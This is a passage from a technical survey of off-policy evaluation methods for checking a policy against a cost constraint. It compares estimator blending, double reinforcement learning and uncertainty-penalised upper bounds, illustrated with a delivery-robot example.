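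In the other problems, MAGIC roughly matched the better of the model and the weighted doubly robust estimator. The match was less close with very little data, and in ModelWin its error gradually became larger than the model's as the log grew. Thomas and Brunskill suspect that errors in the estimated covariances and biases are the cause.

In the larger comparison by Voloshin and colleagues, MAGIC combined with fitted Q evaluation came within 10% of the best estimator's error in 30% of the conditions, compared with 24% for fitted Q evaluation alone. They recommend the combination when the model is severely misspecified, but note that the user has to choose which partial estimates to include.

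Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, consider combining an unbiased estimate with one whose bias is unknown. They explain that for a single number such as $J$, no combination has a lower mean squared error than the unbiased estimate at every possible size of the bias. If the two estimates are independent, estimating the bias is at least as hard as the original problem, because their difference contains the noise of both.

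Oberst and colleagues compared several blends in a simulation with two equally noisy estimates. The simplest blend treats the difference between the estimates as the bias, which corresponds to a MAGIC interval of zero width. It improved on the unbiased estimate as long as the bias was below about two standard errors. Most of the blends did worst when the bias was between three and five standard errors, large enough to hurt accuracy but still hard to detect.

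The bias of the robot's model is 0.8 standard errors of the weighted estimate with 50 crossings, 3.5 with 1,000 and 35 with 100,000. The 1,000-crossing log is in the bad range. With the pseudocode's interval, the blend's root mean squared error on that log is roughly 0.03, compared with 0.02 for the weighted estimate alone, so blending makes even the squared error worse.

### Changing the blend for a constraint

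Only underestimates of cost are dangerous, but penalising downward bias alone, and treating any estimate above the interval as unbiased, would not prevent the robot's false pass. The model's estimate is already below the interval, so its penalty would stay the same. The change would only give more weight to models that overstate the cost.

A stronger proposal is to measure the distance of every estimate, including the weighted doubly robust one, from the upper end of the interval. With 50 crossings and a 90% interval, the model's distance is 0.22 and the weighted estimate's is 0.15, so the weighted estimate gets all the blending weight and the blended estimate is 0.11. The same happens with 1,000 crossings. But the evaluator loses all the variance reduction from blending and still faces the weighted estimate's 31% chance of a false pass with 1,000 crossings. The evaluator may also reject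 good policies when a model overstates their cost. Both proposals need testing before anyone relies on them.

Narrowing the interval is a smaller change. In every setting that Oberst and colleagues simulated, the blend without any interval tolerated more bias than the alternatives before it became worse than the unbiased estimate. For the robot, the blend without an interval gives 0.104 with 1,000 crossings but only 0.065 with 50. The blending weights are non-negative, which keeps the result between the lowest and highest estimates, so a model estimate far below the limit pulls the blend down whenever it gets much weight. An evaluator who uses MAGIC unchanged should report the blending weights with the estimate, because a weight of 1 on the model means that the verdict depends entirely on the model.

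### Later methods for selecting and combining estimators

**SWITCH** chooses between the model and the weights separately for each action. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) introduced it for one-step problems. As *Off-Policy Evaluation Using Information Borrowing and Context-Based Switching* (2021) describes it, SWITCH uses importance sampling when an action's weight is below a threshold and the model when the weight is above it.

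With a threshold of 2, the robot's slow crossings contribute their correct 0.01 and the model contributes $0.5\times0.038=0.019$ for the fast ones, so the estimate is 0.029, even lower than the model's own. When the behaviour policy was cautious, SWITCH uses the model for the actions most likely to be dangerous.

The threshold therefore matters, and one cautious way to set it is to assume the worst about the model. The target policy goes fast half of the time and a crossing costs at most 1, so the model's part of the estimate could be wrong by up to 0.5. That is far more than the standard error of importance sampling even with 50 crossings, so an evaluator using this bound would keep the weights. *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) proves that, with the right choice of actions to switch, the estimator has the smallest possible worst-case squared error up to a constant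 factor. With enough data, this best version is the same as importance sampling.

**SLOPE** does not need a bias estimate. Su, Srinath and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation*, sort the available estimates from highest to lowest variance and draw an interval around each, in practice four standard errors to either side. The procedure moves down the list while all the intervals so far share at least one point, and selects the last estimate that meets this condition. Su et al. describe this as an optimistic view of bias, because while the intervals overlap, all the estimates could be unbiased, so the one with the lowest variance is the best choice.

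Their theorem states that, with high probability, the error of the selected estimate is at most

$$6\left(1+\frac1\kappa\right)\min_i\left\{B_i+C_i\right\}$$

where $B_i$ bounds the bias of estimate $i$, $C_i$ bounds its random error, and $\kappa$ is the smallest ratio between the random-error bounds of neighbouring estimates. The bias bounds must not decrease along the list. The user does not need to know them.

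For the robot, this optimism is riskier than MAGIC's. If both estimates equal their averages, the intervals around 0.11 and 0.038 overlap until the log has about 2,200 crossings, and until then SLOPE selects the model and reports 0.038. The theorem doesn't rule out this error, because its error bound with 1,000 crossings is about 1.1, which is more than the highest possible cost of a crossing.

Su and colleagues used SLOPE to choose how many steps to correct in 106 experimental conditions. Its squared error was significantly lower than MAGIC's in 25% of them and significantly higher in 16%. When they repeated the Hybrid experiment with 500 trajectories, SLOPE selected exactly two steps for correction in 90% of the runs.

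SLOPE needs candidates that can be sensibly ordered, which is possible for partial estimates of different lengths but not for unrelated methods. *Policy-Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022) raises this limitation and proposes a way to choose among different classes of estimator. *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (2024) describes an earlier alternative that requires logs from several behaviour policies. The evaluator treats one of these policies as the target, computes its true value from its own log, and selects the estimator that comes closest to that value. The chosen estimator is the best one for this stand-in target but may not be the best for the real one.

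Suppose the robot has two logs, from policies that go fast at 8% and 12% of crossings. A model that ignores speed, fitted to the first log, predicts a cost of 0.034 for the second policy, whose true cost is 0.042. The same model is wrong by 0.076 for the target policy, which goes fast half of the time, even though its error for the second policy is less than 0.01.

**OPERA** combines any set of estimators. Nie and colleagues recompute each estimator on resamples of the log and measure how far the results fall from that estimator's value on the full log. They use these distances to estimate the errors and choose blending weights that sum to 1 but may be negative. On all six robot datasets they tried, combining only four versions of fitted Q evaluation with OPERA gave a lower error than averaging the four or using the one with the smallest estimated error.

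OPERA's procedure measures each estimator against its own value, which captures its variance but almost none of its bias, so a model that is stable but wrong looks accurate. In a simulated sepsis task with some of the patient's state hidden, fitted Q evaluation had a true mean squared error of 0.098. OPERA's procedure estimated this error as 0.016, and a version of MAGIC's procedure estimated it as 0.495. Nie and colleagues count OPERA's estimate as more accurate, and it is closer in absolute terms, but it is about a sixth of the true error, while MAGIC's is about five times too high. For a constraint, overstating the model's error is safer because it shifts weight away from the model.

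The OPERA algorithm would give the robot's model estimate a weight of about 1.23 and its weighted doubly robust estimate a weight of −0.23. The two estimates rise and fall together, so subtracting some of the noisier one cancels part of the noise. The combined estimate is $1.23\times0.038-0.23\times0.11\approx0.02$, which is lower than either estimate, and more data does not change it.

The paper's consistency proof assumes a different calculation, which uses a consistent estimator as the reference for all the others. With the weighted doubly robust estimate as the reference, the blend for 1,000 crossings is 0.106. Nie and colleagues tested a variant of this kind in four sepsis settings. It was slightly better than the standard version in two and slightly worse in the other two. A variant with MAGIC's bias estimate was worse than the standard version in all four.

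Evaluators can also use weights to choose the model. Jain and colleagues decide when to stop training a cost model using its squared errors on the logged data, which they weight towards the target policy and correct for overfitting. They then use the selected model to compute both a model-based and a doubly robust estimate. The model-based estimate is of the policy's value under the model, so only the doubly robust one estimates its true value. If every candidate model omits speed, selecting the best one does not remove the resulting bias.

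**Combining only unbiased estimators** removes the need to estimate bias. *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) borrows this approach from meta-analysis, which pools results from separate studies. It estimates the covariance between several unbiased estimators and computes the combination with the lowest variance. The combination was more precise than the individual estimators in simulations and on public recommendation data.

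For the robot, an evaluator could combine importance sampling with the ordinary doubly robust estimator. The best weights are about −4.9 and 5.9. They lower the variance per crossing from the doubly robust estimator's 0.466 to 0.405, as low as with a perfect model. The negative weight doesn't bias the estimate, because the average stays at 0.11 when the weights are fixed and sum to 1. The standard error with 1,000 crossings is still 0.020, twice the gap between the true cost and the limit.

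## Efficient estimation: double reinforcement learning

Without further assumptions about how stops occur, no estimator can reliably have a variance below 0.405 per robot crossing, which is the variance with a perfect cost model. Over long episodes, this limit becomes very large unless the evaluator can assume the Markov property. Double reinforcement learning uses that assumption to replace the product of importance weights with an occupancy ratio. But the evaluator usually has to learn the ratio from the log, so the estimate depends on two learned parts, both of which can be wrong.

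### Influence functions and the efficiency bound

An influence function measures how much a single trajectory moves an estimate. In a large log, most estimators behave like the true cost plus an average of independent terms:

$$\hat J\approx J(\pi)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(\tau_i)$$

The function $\phi$ is the influence function. It averages zero, and the variance of the estimate is the average of $\phi^2$ divided by $n$. For the doubly robust estimator with a perfect model, the influence of one robot crossing is $\rho(c-Q)$:

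| Logged crossing | Share of the log | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, with a stop | 2% | +4.0 |
| Fast, without a stop | 8% | −1.0 |
| Slow, with a stop | 1.8% | +0.54 |
| Slow, without a stop | 88.2% | −0.01 |

In a log of 1,000 crossings, each fast crossing with a stop raises the estimate by about 0.004. The squared influences average 0.405, and almost 80% of that average comes from the 2% of crossings in the first row.

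Different estimators have different influence functions. The influence function with the smallest average square is the efficient influence function, and its average square is the semiparametric efficiency bound. "Semiparametric" means the evaluator wants a single number and assumes no particular formula for the costs or transitions. The bound equals the largest Cramér-Rao bound among smooth parametric models that contain the true system and satisfy the evaluator's assumptions. For histories with discrete observations, the semiparametric bound agrees with Jiang and Li's result.

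The bound applies to regular estimators, whose errors keep the same distribution when the system changes by an amount too small to detect from the log. Without this condition, an estimator that always returned 0.11 would be perfect for this robot, with zero variance, even though it would be wrong if the stop rates changed slightly. A related result gives a lower bound on the worst error of any estimator over systems very close to the true one.

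Knowing the behaviour policy makes the bound easier to reach but does not lower it, because the target policy's cost does not depend on which policy collected the data.

### From a product of weights to an occupancy ratio

If the Markov property holds, two trajectories that reach the same state and take the same action have the same expected future, however they got there. The evaluator can therefore give both the same weight, the average of their cumulative weights:

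$$\omega_t(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\rho_{1:t}\mid s_t=s,\,a_t=a\right]=\frac{p_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)}{p_{\pi_b}(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)}$$

This is the occupancy ratio at step $t$. Averaging the weights removes the noise that comes from differences between earlier paths. Kallus and Uehara introduced the resulting estimator in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*. It is the doubly robust estimator with $\hat\omega_t$ in place of $\rho_{1:t}$:

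$$\hat J_{\text{DRL}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat V\!\left(s_1^{(i)}\right)+\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\,\hat\omega_t\!\left(s_t^{(i)},a_t^{(i)}\right)\delta_t^{(i)}\right]$$

They also derived the efficiency bounds with and without the Markov property. For one trajectory without discounting, the bound with the property is

$$\mathrm{Var}\left[V(s_1)\right]+\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\omega_t^2\,\mathrm{Var}\left[c_t+V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\right]\right]$$

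Without the Markov assumption, the bound has $\rho_{1:t}^2$ in place of $\omega_t^2$ and conditions on the whole history. The Markov bound is never higher, because $\omega_t$ is an average of $\rho_{1:t}$ and the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares.

How fast the two bounds grow depends on the weights. If no occupancy ratio exceeds a fixed number $C'$, the Markov bound is at most $C'c_{\max}^2H^2$, which grows with the square of the horizon. The bound for histories generally grows exponentially, provided that the two policies stay different and the costs stay random. For the robot's unrelated crossings, the occupancy ratio is just the weight for the current speed, so each extra crossing adds 0.405 to the Markov bound. It multiplies the other bound by almost 2.8:

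| Crossings per trajectory | Bound for histories | Bound with the Markov property |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| 5 | 37 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 6,200 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 170 million | 8.1 |

The occupancy ratio can be large. Suppose the chance of a stop depends on how many fast crossings the robot has already made, because they wear out its brakes, and the evaluator adds this count to the state. Every path to a given count has the same cumulative weight, so averaging over the paths leaves the weight unchanged and the bound grows exponentially again. The same happens whenever the state is the entire history.

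Leaving a relevant part of the past out of the state makes the estimate precise but wrong. Suppose fast driving overheats the motor, so the robot stops at the next crossing with probability 0.20 after a fast crossing and 0.02 after a slow one, whatever its current speed. If the state does not include the previous speed, the occupancy ratio at the second crossing depends only on the current speed, and the estimated stop rate there averages 0.038 when the true rate is 0.11. The ordinary doubly robust estimator would average 0.11 because its cumulative weight includes the first action.

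When the behaviour policy is known, the ordinary estimator is also safer even if the Markov property holds, because its weights are exact while the occupancy ratio must still be estimated from data. Kallus and Uehara describe this as a choice between robustness and lower variance.

*Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019), a follow-up on infinite horizons, separates the Markov property from the assumption that the system's rules do not change over time. If the rules can change, estimation is generally feasible only when the two policies are similar enough relative to the discount factor. For the robot, the bound for histories is infinite unless $\gamma$ is below 0.6. If the system is Markov and its rules are fixed, the squared error can shrink with the total number of logged steps, not just with the number of trajectories. Even one long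 trajectory can be enough, as long as the occupancy ratio is bounded and the influence of the starting state gradually fades.

### Estimating both parts

Cross-fitting works as it does for the ordinary doubly robust estimator, except that the evaluator fits two functions, the cost-to-go $\hat Q_t$ and the occupancy ratio $\hat\omega_t$. For each part of the data, the evaluator fits both functions on the other parts and plugs them into the formula for each trajectory in the part left out. The evaluator then averages the results over all trajectories.

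Fitted Q evaluation can estimate the cost-to-go. If the behaviour policy is known, the ratio equals $\rho_t$ times the average of $\rho_{1:t-1}$ among trajectories that reach the same state, so an evaluator can estimate it by regressing the cumulative weights on the state. Those weights may be extremely noisy over long episodes, which makes the regression difficult. Kallus and Uehara suggest working forward one step at a time instead. The evaluator starts with a weight of 1, multiplies it by the current $\rho_t$, regresses the result on the next state, and repeats.

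Many methods for discounted problems with fixed rules look for a ratio that balances the data. When the log is weighted by the correct ratio, it must satisfy an equation linking visits to each state with visits one step earlier. These methods test the equation with a set of functions and choose the ratio with the smallest worst violation. Van der Laan and Kallus (2026) point out in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* that the usual guarantees require the set of functions to be rich enough to detect the errors of every candidate ratio.

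Their own method uses no test functions. It starts with a guess of the ratio, follows the weighted data one step forward under the target policy, mixes in the starting states, and fits a new ratio to the result. Each exact update multiplies the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true ratio by at most $\gamma$. Because the fitting step uses the same divergence, the class of candidates only has to contain the true ratio. The updates themselves can fall outside the class, which would cause problems in fitted Q evaluation. The theory still assumes that the log covers the target policy.

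When coverage fails, a variant of the method counts only what happens before the target policy first reaches a state and action missing from the log. Van der Laan and Kallus call the result a conservative lower bound on value, which is correct for non-negative rewards. For a constraint cost, a lower bound is on the unsafe side. The variant also estimates the share $m$ of the target policy's discounted visits that the log covers, so an evaluator could make the bound safe by assuming the worst about the rest:

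$$J(\pi)\le J_{\text{covered}}+\frac{(1-m)\,c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

For a robot that had always gone slow, the covered cost of a single crossing is 0.01 and $m$ is 0.5. Setting $\gamma=0$ for a one-step problem gives an upper bound of 0.51, the same as the earlier worst-case estimate. The bound would need a further margin to allow for errors in the estimated ratio and in $m$.

### Why the bias is a product of two errors

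Double reinforcement learning can reach the efficiency bound even when the estimates of both parts converge slowly. The one-step case shows why. Treat the estimated weight $\hat\rho$ and the cost model $\hat Q$ as fixed, as cross-fitting allows. The average cost after an action is $Q$, so the bias is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat J]-J=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\hat V-V+\hat\rho\,(Q-\hat Q)\right]$$

The correct weights turn averages over the log into averages under the target policy, so $\hat V-V$ has the same average as $-\rho\,(Q-\hat Q)$. Substituting gives

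$$\mathbb{E}[\hat J]-J=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[(\hat\rho-\rho)(Q-\hat Q)\right]$$

Each term is the error in the weight times the error in the cost model, so the estimate is right on average if either error is zero everywhere or if the two errors never occur in the same place.

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation*, prove the corresponding result for long episodes. The error in the occupancy ratio replaces the error in the weight, and the expected residual replaces the error in the cost model. They note that this double robustness reduces bias but does not guarantee lower variance. When the starting states and the logged transitions are independent samples, the doubly robust estimate has at least as high a variance as the model-based estimate.

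Suppose both errors shrink in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 trajectories, each might be around 0.1 and their product would be 0.01, about the size of a typical standard error, $1/\sqrt n$. If the errors shrink slightly faster, the bias eventually becomes negligible next to the standard error, and the usual confidence interval is valid. A model-based estimate has no second factor to reduce an error of 0.1. The product matters in practice because flexible methods such as random forests and neural networks often converge more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$.

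The log may have to be very large before the bias is negligible relative to the standard error. If each error shrinks as $n^{-0.3}$, the bias shrinks as $n^{-0.6}$ and the standard error as $n^{-0.5}$, so a thousand times as much data only halves the ratio of bias to standard error.

For the delivery robot, suppose the log gives the chance of going fast as 0.125 instead of the true 0.10, and the cost model leaves out speed. The weights are then 4 for fast crossings instead of 5, and 0.571 for slow ones instead of 0.556. The bias is

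$$0.1\times(4-5)\times0.162+0.9\times(0.571-0.556)\times(-0.018)\approx-0.0165$$

The estimate averages 0.0935, so the policy wrongly appears to meet the limit of 0.10. As in the earlier example of the outdated settings file, the estimate would average 0.11 if either part were right.

Any recorded chance above about 0.114 would cause a false pass. With 100,000 crossings, even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, 0.097, is below the limit. The evaluator could find the mistake here by counting, since about 10% of the logged crossings are fast.

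The bias is negative because the weight is too low for the same crossings whose cost the model understates. Double robustness protects against only one failure, and two failures are likely to occur together when they have the same cause. Suppose the behaviour policy used a camera to check whether a crossing was busy, but nobody logged the result. Half of the crossings are busy. The robot went fast at 19% of the quiet crossings and 1% of the busy ones, or 10% overall. At fast speed, it stops 5% of the time at quiet crossings and 35% of the time at busy ones. At slow speed, it stops 2% of the time at both.

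The target policy ignores the camera and goes fast half the time, so its true cost is still 0.11. But the log contains few fast crossings in busy conditions, and only 6.5% of its fast crossings end in a stop. A cost model that includes speed predicts 0.0425, and importance sampling with the overall rate of 10% gives the same estimate. The residuals average zero at both speeds, so the doubly robust estimate is also 0.0425, and all three methods give a false pass.

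Causal inference rules this out by assuming sequential ignorability, meaning that no unrecorded factor affects both the actions and the later outcomes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes it one of the starting assumptions for off-policy evaluation. For the robot, a simple remedy is to log the probability actually used at each crossing, 0.19 or 0.01. The weights are then correct and the estimate averages 0.11, whether or not the cost model accounts for busy crossings.

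If the cost model is wrong but the ratio learned from data converges to the true ratio, the estimate still converges to the true cost, but its confidence interval may be too narrow. Any error in the ratio enters the estimate multiplied by the cost model's error, which does not shrink with more data, and the usual standard error leaves out this source of variation.

### The first experiments

Kallus and Uehara tested their estimator in a simulated system with 30 steps, two actions and a known behaviour policy. They ran tests with both formulas correct, with only the cost-to-go formula wrong, and with only the ratio formula wrong, and repeated each test 50,000 times. The table gives the root mean squared error with 4,500 trajectories.

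| | Both parts right | Cost-to-go wrong | Ratio wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-wise importance sampling | 20.2 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Occupancy ratio alone | 21.5 | 21.5 | 53.5 |
| Model-based estimate | 0.43 | 10.8 | 0.43 |
| Ordinary doubly robust | 6.6 | 34.4 | 6.6 |
| Double reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 5.5 | 0.44 |

Double reinforcement learning was the best method or nearly so in every column, but its accuracy came mostly from the cost-to-go. When the cost-to-go was wrong, the method's error was about 13 times as large, even though the formula for the ratio was right. In the same column, the ordinary doubly robust estimator did worse than importance sampling because large cumulative weights multiplied the model's errors. No test had both the cost-to-go and the ratio wrong, which is the case where the method is not guaranteed to converge.

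They also tested the estimators on two standard tasks, Cliff Walking and Mountain Car, with 500 to 1,500 trajectories. The new estimator had the smallest error at every sample size, but its advantage over the ordinary doubly robust estimator was modest. With 1,500 trajectories, its error was 0.075 compared with 0.098 in Cliff Walking, and 1.69 compared with 1.82 in Mountain Car. The behaviour and target policies were fairly similar mixtures of a learned policy and random actions, which keeps cumulative weights smaller than they would be for a very different target policy.

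### Restricting the cost-to-go when future states are rare

Even with the Markov property, the bound contains the squared occupancy ratio, so the estimate is noisy when the target policy spends much of its time in states that are rare in the log. Van der Laan, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Double Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Long-Term Causal Inference*, explain that this can happen in a randomised experiment. For example, a company might test a new recommendation algorithm for a month to predict its effect over a year. Randomisation guarantees data on users of both algorithms, but those data may not include the habits users would develop after many months with the new one.

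Knowing either the reward function or the transitions exactly would not remove the ratio from the bound, so Van der Laan and colleagues restrict the cost-to-go function, which depends on both. One restriction leaves the cost-to-go under the old system unrestricted and assumes that the difference in cost-to-go between the new and old systems is a linear function of a few features. The log then needs only enough information to estimate those few coefficients and no longer has to cover every state the new system would reach.

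When the restriction is true, imposing it can reduce the error substantially. In one simulation with 5,000 people in the treatment group, the treatment moved people towards states that were rare in the data. Double reinforcement learning without a restriction had a root mean squared error of 0.388, even with the exact occupancy ratio. The restricted estimator's error was 0.211, and giving less weight to noisy transitions reduced it to 0.157. The 95% intervals contained the true value in 87.5% of runs without the restriction and 94.5% with it.

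When the restriction is false, the estimator converges to something other than the true cost. Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of allowed functions, and let $\bar\delta_q(s,a)$ be the expected residual when $q$ serves as the cost-to-go. The method looks for the allowed function with the smallest squared expected residuals over the log:

$$q_{\mathcal H}=\arg\min_{q\in\mathcal H}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\bar\delta_q(s,a)^2\right]$$

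The cost that $q_{\mathcal H}$ predicts for the target policy is the projection, written $J_{\mathcal H}$ here. Van der Laan and colleagues add a second correction to the estimator so that its confidence interval remains valid for $J_{\mathcal H}$ when the restriction is false. They also give an exact formula for the gap between the projection and the true cost:

$$J-J_{\mathcal H}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\left(\omega-\omega_{\mathcal H}\right)\bar\delta_{q_{\mathcal H}}\right]$$

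Here $\omega$ is the discounted occupancy ratio and $\omega_{\mathcal H}$ is the closest approximation to it that the restriction allows. The gap is second-order because it is a product of two approximation errors. It is very small when both errors are small and zero when either is zero. Unlike the earlier product of estimation errors, it does not shrink as the log grows.

The robot's model without speed is a restriction of this kind, which allows only constant functions. The projection is the best-fitting constant, 0.038. The closest constant to the importance weights is 1, so the gap is

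$$0.1\times(5-1)\times0.162+0.9\times(0.556-1)\times(-0.018)\approx0.072$$

The earlier 95% confidence interval for 1,000 crossings, which ends at 0.050, is valid for the projection. Of such intervals, 95% would contain the projection's value of 0.038, but almost none would contain the true constraint cost of 0.11. An evaluator who compared the interval's upper end with the limit would pass the policy based on the projection rather than the true constraint cost.

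The weighting that helped in the simulation makes this error worse. If the restriction is true, the best weight for each state and action is one divided by the variance of its residual. When the cost is a rare event, the variance is highest where the event is most likely, so the safest situations get the most weight. For the robot, this weighting moves the projection from 0.038 to 0.022. Van der Laan and colleagues recommend the weights only when the restriction is correct, because under a false restriction they change the quantity being estimated.

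In simulations with a false restriction and a flexible fit for the corrections, the intervals contained the projection 93.5% of the time, averaged over 18 settings. The researchers separately reported the distance from the projection to the true value.

They also applied the method to a trial of phone notifications that encouraged people with high blood pressure to walk more. The data covered 287 participants and 179,165 transitions. The target policy sent more activity messages to people who had recently been inactive, and the outcome was the logarithm of the steps taken in the next hour. With a linear cost-to-go, the estimated difference from the trial's own policy was −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.64 to 0.18. A more flexible version of double reinforcement learning gave −0.09, with an interval from −1.53 to 1.35. Restricting the cost-to-go to be linear therefore reduced the standard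 error by 71%.

We can't tell from that reduction whether the linear form is right, because the robot's false restriction produces a similar reduction (70%). Comparing the trial's two intervals doesn't settle it either, because the flexible interval is wide enough to contain all of the other.

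## Upper bounds on cost from model ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Over long episodes, importance weights may be too noisy to use and occupancy ratios too hard to learn, leaving the evaluator with only the cost model. The evaluator can then add a margin to the model's estimate instead of correcting it. This gives a pessimistic bound, an estimate raised so that the true cost should lie below it. The margin depends on the model's uncertainty, which is often measured by the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models that all predict the same quantity.

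### The highest cost over a set of plausible models

The most direct method collects every model consistent with the log and takes the highest cost any of them predicts for the target policy. If the true system is in the set, the true cost cannot exceed this value.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, define such a set with two functions learned from data, a nominal prediction $\hat f(s,a)$ of the next state and an uncertainty $\hat\sigma(s,a)$. The set $\mathcal F$ contains every model $\tilde f$ that stays within a multiple $\beta$ of the uncertainty, and the bound is the highest cost in the set:

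$$|\tilde f(s,a)-\hat f(s,a)|\le\beta\,\hat\sigma(s,a)\ \text{ for all } s,a,\qquad \bar J(\pi)=\max_{\tilde f\in\mathcal F}J(\pi;\tilde f)$$

The set is called well calibrated if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true system satisfies this condition at every state and action simultaneously. The bound then holds with the same probability.

For the delivery robot, the two stop rates are uncertain. In the average log of 1,000 crossings, the measured rate is 0.20 for fast crossings, with a standard error of 0.04, and 0.02 for slow ones, with a standard error of 0.005. With $\beta=2$, the highest plausible rates are 0.28 and 0.029, so the bound for the target policy is about 0.155, and the policy correctly fails the limit of 0.10. If the log contained no fast crossings, any rate up to 1 would be plausible at that speed, and the bound would be about 0.51, as in the earlier worst-case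 calculation.

The search for the worst model is harder over several steps because the model error that raises the cost most at one state depends on the errors at the states that follow. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) writes each plausible model as $\hat f+\beta\,\eta\,\hat\sigma$, where $\eta(s,a)$ gives a number between −1 and 1 for each component of the state. Searching for the worst model then resembles searching for a policy, with $\eta$ in place of the actions. Wendl and colleagues consider the exact maximum cost intractable to compute and use a penalty instead.

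### Adding a penalty to the cost

Penalties for model uncertainty began as a way to stop policy learning from exploiting a model's errors. MOPO, mentioned earlier, applies them to the reward. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the uncertainty it penalizes comes from a lack of data, not from randomness in the system. MOReL, also from 2020, builds a pessimistic version of the system that discourages policies from leaving well-known regions.

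For a constraint, the evaluator adds the penalty $u(s,a)$ to the predicted cost and simulates the target policy as usual:

$$\hat J_u(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat P}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\big(\hat c(s_t,a_t)+u(s_t,a_t)\big)\right]$$

This is an upper bound on the true cost if the penalty covers the model's one-step error at every state and action. Let $\mathrm{TV}(s,a)$ be the total variation distance between the true and the modelled next-state distributions, and let $V_{\max}$ be the highest possible cost-to-go. The condition is

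$$u(s,a)\ \ge\ \left|c(s,a)-\hat c(s,a)\right|+\gamma\,V_{\max}\,\mathrm{TV}(s,a)$$

The proof uses the simulated-path formula behind the simulation lemma. In that formula, the gap $J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)$ is a discounted sum of one-step errors, each equal to $c-\hat c+\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[V(s')]\right)$. The cost-to-go $V$ lies between 0 and $V_{\max}$, so the difference in parentheses is at most $V_{\max}\,\mathrm{TV}(s_t,a_t)$. By the condition, each term of the sum is then at most $\gamma^{t-1}u(s_t,a_t)$. Therefore

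$$J(\pi)\ \le\ \hat J(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat P}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}u(s_t,a_t)\right]=\hat J_u(\pi)$$

The bound is exact for the permanently faulty machine, which has a true cost of 100 over 100 steps and a predicted cost of 63.4. The total variation distance is 0.01 while the machine is faulty, and the highest possible cost-to-go is the number of steps left. The penalty therefore falls from 0.99 at the first step to zero at the last, and the penalised cost is 100. If the evaluator estimated the model's error at a tenth of its real size, the penalised cost would be 67, and the policy would be judged to meet a limit of 70.

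*Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* includes a separate term in its error bound for whatever the penalty does not cover. In the notation used here, if the penalty leaves out a total variation distance of up to $\varepsilon$ at each step, the "upper bound" can be too low by as much as $\gamma\varepsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

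The model is least reliable where data are missing, so some methods penalize uncertainty differently there. In *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty is proportional to uncertainty when a rollout is inside a trusted region and takes its highest possible value outside it. Rollouts stop when they leave the region, so each incurs the maximum penalty at most once. An evaluator who adapts this method to a constraint must keep that final penalty, because stopping early would otherwise lower the estimated cost.

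### The price of the guarantee

With $\gamma=0.99$ and a cost of at most 1 per step, $V_{\max}$ is 100. A total variation distance of 0.001 then requires a penalty of $0.99\times100\times0.001=0.099$ per step, which adds up to 9.9 over the discounted episode. If the limit is 25, only policies with a predicted cost of 15.1 or less pass. At a distance of 0.0025, the total penalty is 24.75, and only policies with a predicted cost of 0.25 or less pass. Without discounting, a distance of 0.001 at each step adds a total penalty of about 500 over 1,000 steps.

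Errors this small are also hard to verify. The robot would need about 78,000 slow crossings to estimate their stop rate of 0.02 to within 0.001, at two standard errors, and 640,000 fast crossings to estimate their rate of 0.20 as precisely. A system with many states would need comparable precision at each state, unless there is good reason for the model to share data between states.

The penalty is large because it allows for the possibility that any misplaced probability led to the worst possible future. If the evaluator knows that the system always recovers quickly enough for the cost-to-go to differ by at most 2 between any two states, 2 can replace $V_{\max}$ in the proof, and the same error adds only 0.2. But this is an assumption about the true system, and an unrecognised permanent fault would violate it.

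Wendl and colleagues prove a version of the bound for systems with normally distributed noise. They simulate the policy in the nominal model with the cost $c+\lambda\lVert\hat\sigma\rVert$, and show that the result is at least the highest cost over the plausible set when

$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt p)\,\beta}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}}$$

Here $p$ is the number of state variables, $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ is the standard deviation of the system's noise, and $\bar C$ is an upper bound on the cost per step. The noise is in the denominator because the same error in the predicted mean leaves less overlap between the true and predicted distributions when the noise is smaller.

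With $\gamma=0.99$, $\bar C=1$, four state variables, $\beta=2$ and noise of 0.1, the multiplier is 5,940. An uncertainty of 0.001, a hundredth of the noise, then adds 594 to a discounted cost that cannot exceed 100. A smaller multiplier is enough, because two normal distributions with the same noise have a total variation distance of at most 0.4 times the distance between their means, divided by the noise. Using this bound in the earlier condition gives a multiplier of about 790, which still adds 79.

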